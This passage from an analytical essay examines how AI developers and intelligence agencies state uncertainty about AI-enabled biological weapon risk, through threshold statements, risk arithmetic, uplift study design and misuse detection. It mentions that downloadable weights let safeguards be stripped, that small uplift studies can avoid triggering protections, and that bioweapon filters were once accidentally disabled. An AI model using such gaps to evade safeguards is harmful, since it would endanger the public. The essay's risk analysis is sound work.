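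Low confidence is therefore a reason to investigate further and keep precautions ready, but not necessarily to pay for them now. There is more reason for concern if analysts have reported the most plausible figure instead of the average. For the second kind of attack, the most plausible figure would be 0.1%, a tenth of the real probability.

### Confidence as room to move

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2018 that "confidence" combines three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how far new information could move the estimate. They proposed reporting each separately. The third, which they call responsiveness, is the most useful to someone deciding whether to act now or wait.

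An analyst might write that the chance of an attack is 1%, and that after a six-month investigation the estimate will probably be close to 0.1% but could be as high as 9%. This range resembles a credible interval, but it covers the analyst's own future estimate. As with conditional forecasts, the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one, so an analyst who expects the estimate to rise on average should raise it now.

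In January 2025, a CIA spokesperson promised to keep evaluating any credible new information "that could change CIA's assessment" (Israel Hayom, 2025). The 2021 assessment specified that either of two discoveries would allow a firmer answer: how the virus first passed from an animal to a person, or that a Wuhan laboratory had been handling the virus or a close relative before the outbreak. Neither statement indicated how far the estimate might move or how likely such information was to emerge.

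In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments, national security professionals judged risky decisions differently depending on which of the three kinds of confidence they read about. People with little forecasting experience could also tell the three apart. These results are encouraging, but estimating all three in a real crisis is harder than distinguishing them in an experiment.

One difficulty is that responsiveness depends on what information becomes available. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 60% chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If China opened all its records, the agency might expect its estimate to move to near either 95% or 10%. (To be consistent with its current 60%, it would have to give the higher figure a 59% chance.) If China kept them closed, the agency might expect its estimate to stay between 55% and 65%. It would therefore have to forecast whether China will open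 its records before it could state its confidence in the 60% estimate.

An estimate can also be unlikely to change because analysts have little prospect of getting new evidence. A careful group planning a biological attack might leave no trace until the attack itself, in which case analysts should expect to learn very little in the next six months. A minister who hears that the estimate probably won't change may find that reassuring, even though the only reason is that the agencies can't detect the plot. Reporting the reliability of the evidence alongside the estimate's responsiveness to new information would make this clear, but it makes each judgement longer and more complicated. Analysts who rarely use a seven-word scale may not want to report three measures of confidence.

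The proposal does have an advantage over present labels, because people can check it. If an agency records how far it expects its estimates to move, reviewers can later compare this with how far they did move. The COVID-19 assessments show why that would be useful. In 2021, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies judged with low confidence that the virus had a natural origin, and three and a half years later all five still favoured that explanation. The published words would be the same whether their estimates had barely moved or had fallen from 75% to 51%.

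## What AI developers mean when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability

Intelligence agencies have separate words for likelihood and confidence. AI developers often write that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability in a new model, which expresses neither. Readers can easily mistake this statement for a forecast of an attack.

### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections for models whose capabilities cross certain thresholds. In 2025, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it hadn't determined whether the model had this ability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not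 rule out the need" for the stronger protections, so it activated them as a precaution.

The main evidence was that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of making a weapon, and that some outside testers reported it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Neither showed how often a real person would succeed in making one. Anthropic kept open the option of dropping the protections if further tests ruled out the dangerous capability.

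OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements that summer. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below its threshold for help with CBRN weapons.

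By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training produce known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1. It treated this model as if it did, and judged that it did not cross CB-2. In June, Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 and CB-2, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

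The CB-2 verdict depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They rated its usefulness from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The testers found that the model rarely had original ideas and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

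In a less reassuring exercise from the same system card, five teams used the model on a defensive problem in plant disease, and the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. So the model may already replace some specialist knowledge, even if nobody has rated it the equal of a leading expert.

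### Who has to prove what

When it released Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic explained that its policy required stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The company therefore had to show that a model didn't need the protections, much as a drug manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe. Withholding approval does not mean the regulator has found the drug dangerous.

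A developer may be unable to rule out a capability because the model is strong or because the tests are weak. If a test becomes so easy that harmless and dangerous models both get full marks, the developer can no longer use it to rule out the capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic is less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The article also reports that OpenAI was slowing a release because it couldn't rule out critical capabilities, but these were hacking capabilities, which have no direct bearing on CBRN attacks.

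Developers still need judgement when a test has a numerical cut-off. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gave a "rule-out threshold" of 0.6 for a test of AI research skill, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. That meant only that the company could no longer use this test to show that the model was weaker than a junior researcher. The company also surveyed 16 of its technical staff, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher, and it rated the risk from automated research "very low".

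Precaution can also leave open whether a model has the dangerous capability. Once the protections are in place, more testing is unlikely to change what the company does, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. More than a year after Opus 4, it still couldn't say with confidence whether its much stronger models had the capability that first led it to activate the protections.

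### From a 10% credence to an annual risk

A developer can be right to guard against a dangerous capability that its model probably doesn't have. Suppose extra protections cost $20 million a year, and would prevent $1 billion of expected damage a year if the model has the capability and none if it doesn't. They are worth buying whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 2%. A developer that puts this chance at 10% should activate them, even though it believes they are 90% likely to be unnecessary.

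The next table shows the steps from that 10% to an annual risk of attack. All the figures are invented, and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | 10% | 10% |
| Someone seriously tries to use it for an attack this year | 5% | 0.5% |
| That person gets past the safeguards | 20% | 0.1% |
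| The technical work succeeds | 10% | 0.01% |
| The authorities don't stop the attack | 50% | 0.005% |
| The attack causes mass casualties | 20% | 0.001% |

Five more factors turn a 10% credence into an annual risk of 1 in 100,000. The model adds less risk than that, because some of these attackers would have succeeded without it.

If researchers proved that the capability existed, the annual risk would rise tenfold, to 0.01%. If the credence stayed at 10%, but the chance of an attempt were 50% instead of 5% and the model had no safeguards, the risk would be 0.05%, or fifty times the original figure. The developer would still make the same statement about the capability as in the original example.

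Righetti's lone-attacker model, with its annual risk of 0.15% at baseline and about 1.0% in the AI scenario, allows a less artificial calculation. Someone with a 10% credence in that scenario should put the risk at 0.1 × 1.0% + 0.9 × 0.15%, or about 0.24%. (This treats Righetti's medians as probabilities, which probably makes it too low.)

### Anthropic's own numbers

In August 2026 Anthropic published probabilities for some of the steps to an attack with a novel weapon. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), gives them as a 1% to 10% chance that each capable group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. The overall estimate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade.

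Multiplying the three low figures gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the three high ones gives 1 in 500. Each is a tenth of the corresponding overall figure, so the overall estimate is consistent with there being about ten capable groups.

The overall range is 400-fold because it combines all the lowest values and all the highest values. If each range is a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution and the errors are independent, the overall range narrows to about 0.02% to 0.6% per decade, or roughly 35-fold. As with Righetti's model, the 400-fold range is appropriate if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

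The blogger thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low. Large states have tried to build such weapons before, and the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic thinks an attempt is probably under way. With ten groups, the published range implies a 10% to 65% chance of at least one attempt, so only the upper part of the range fits that belief.

Anthropic calls the overall chemical and biological risk from its models "low, but still not negligible". A probability of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, which few people would call high. But Anthropic also suggests that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much harm. A 0.2% annual chance of that greater harm would mean at least twice the expected damage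 of a 1% chance of a COVID-scale event.

### Three dates that people merge

"When will AI enable a biological attack?" could refer to three dates. The capability date is when a model could give enough help if nothing restrained it. The misuse date is when many people can actually get that help. The attack date is when someone uses it to carry out an attack.

How likely a dangerous capability is to be misused depends largely on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and ban users. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall it. Theft of the weights could have the same result.

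For some specialised tools, the capability and misuse dates may be almost the same. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering argues that chatbots are not the most important AI tools for designing biological molecules. NTI (2026) reports that developers have released some specialised tools openly and kept others private. Kaelber adds that AI still doesn't let anyone manufacture a virus without vital supplies, so neither date guarantees an attack.

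Surveys can also combine different dates in one statement. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% of more than 100 national security experts think AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The 70% is the share of experts who agree with the statement, not the probability of an attack within three years. An expert who expects the annual risk to rise from 0.1% to 0.2% could agree with it.

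The table shows which date each developer statement concerns.

| Statement | Date it concerns |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: could not rule out the need for stronger protections | Capability, which the model may already have |
| OpenAI, July 2025: "High" biological capability as a precaution | Capability, which the model may already have |
| Google DeepMind, August 2025: early-warning level reached | Capability, which may be near |
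| Anthropic, 2026: CB-1 treated as met, CB-2 not crossed | Capability, for two different kinds of attacker |
| Anthropic, 2026: risk "low, but still not negligible" | Misuse and attack, with safeguards in place |
| Anthropic, August 2026: 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade | Attack or accidental release |

Only the last row gives a probability over a stated period. None of the statements gives a predicted year for an attack, and one may never happen.

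### Making the judgement statistical

The Amazon study of attack plans, which confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks, also includes a proposal for how developers should test for such improvements. Gupta and colleagues want developers to settle three things before collecting data: who counts as a non-expert, which attacks and stages the study covers, and what result counts as "material" uplift. In their study, participants planning chemical or biological attacks had to have some college-level training in the field but no degree in it. In every scenario, the goal was 100 or more casualties.

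The study divided participants into three groups. One planned without the model, one planned with it from the start, and one wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. This separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Uplift, measured against public tools such as a search engine, counts as material if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Some plans written with the model got expert-level ratings for their instructions in fields where the study confirmed no material uplift. A model can therefore give excellent instructions without making people's plans much better than they would have been without it.

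The proposal makes results easier to compare, but it also reverses the burden of proof. A significance test starts by assuming no uplift and looks for evidence against that. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the pooled estimate of uplift ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1 (no uplift), a significance test would not confirm any uplift, and the model would be cleared. But the interval also includes 2, so a developer required to rule out a doubling could not do so, and protections would be triggered.

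Small studies make this conflict worse because their wide intervals usually include both 1 and 2. A developer that must add protections only after confirming uplift can avoid them by running small studies, while one that must rule uplift out has a reason to run large ones. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of novices succeeded, as in Active Site's internet group, a study would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, which is six times as many as the trial had.

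Testing many things at once makes a false alarm more likely. Four kinds of weapon and two forms of help require at least eight comparisons. If the model helped with none of them, eight independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Analysts can correct for this, but the correction makes real uplift harder to confirm.

The 90th-percentile rule that Anterola and colleagues described partly avoids the conflict, because more uncertainty makes protections more likely, but a developer would still have to choose the limit and defend it.

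### What five cases and 133 million exchanges can show

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that these scientists intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

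The cases are good evidence that some researchers Anthropic tries to exclude still reach its models by hiding their locations. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of an attack. Anthropic picked the five as notable examples, so they are not a count of all such cases. If its investigators detect half of them, the true number might be around ten, and if they detect one in twenty, around a hundred. A higher number next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

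The link from this kind of research to an attack is also unclear, since the same work can lead to a vaccine. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one of these states has a secret weapons programme that uses AI, and that Anthropic would have a 90% chance of finding cases like these if the programme exists and a 75% chance if it doesn't, because civilian scientists use AI too. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so finding such cases raises the reader's estimate from 10% to about 12%.

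The cases also involve working scientists, some with state support. A search for state institutions would miss the lone attackers in Righetti's model, so the findings can't confirm or correct the model's estimate of how often such people attempt an attack.

Anthropic concluded that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientists were using the models "to develop biological weapons". An expert quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* was more careful and said that nobody knew whether the research was meant for weapons, but that gain-of-function work (research that gives an organism new or stronger properties) at a military institution was concerning.

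Finding no misuse can be just as uninformative. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a mistaken setting left the biological filters off for about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. After discovering this, Anthropic had a model search the roughly 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

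At Righetti's rate for graduates, 0.03 serious attempts per million people a year, 50,000 people would be expected to make about 0.001 attempts in eleven months. Even at the much higher rate that the 2025 survey implied for PhDs, 10 per million, the chance of no attempt would be 63%. The clean result is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous unfiltered access would be if a real attacker had it.

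### Too alarming, or too mild

Kaelber writes that people have received insiders' warnings about AI as everything from "prescient humility" to "a hoax or marketing stunt". The sceptics have some grounds for doubt. Developers have activated biological safeguards based on proxy tasks and expert impressions, without showing that a novice could make a weapon, and a company may benefit if people believe its product is extraordinarily powerful. A developer that activates safeguards when it sees a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability should also expect about nine in ten activations to be unnecessary, so a series of them is poor evidence that the danger is real.

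Other critics think the labels understate the risk, because the developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and grades the result. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and that Anthropic thinks its models may give significant uplift without meeting the new standard. In June Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which would have made it hard to say that the model was below the old threshold. Anthropic still put extra restrictions on biology research for Mythos 5 and 5.1, so the new wording changed its conclusion about the threshold more than it changed the precautions.

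The filter failure supports the same criticism. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February, when the filters were off for contractors and nobody had noticed. In August, Anthropic changed the February rating to "low" and said the discovery made other unknown failures more likely. An outside auditor might also have missed the problem, but the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an audit of these reports, hadn't asked for one.

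Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the developers' risk reports and safety policies they have examined. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research, but the review did not cover CBRN weapons. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with Anthropic highest, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

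The tests may also be too reassuring. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments can create "a false sense of security" if they rely on weak benchmarks or assume that attackers need hands-on skills that AI can't teach. Active Site's trial gives that last assumption some support, but it tested models from 2025.

The two criticisms are compatible, because the first is mainly about the probability of an attack and the second is mainly about what the models can do. Developers could partly answer both by publishing the probability they assign to a model having crossed the threshold, with the wording fixed in advance and an outside reviewer checking the evidence. If Anthropic had done this for Opus 4 in May 2025, readers would know whether "could not rule out" meant 5% or 50%, and could have compared the number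 with the results of the laboratory trial that summer.
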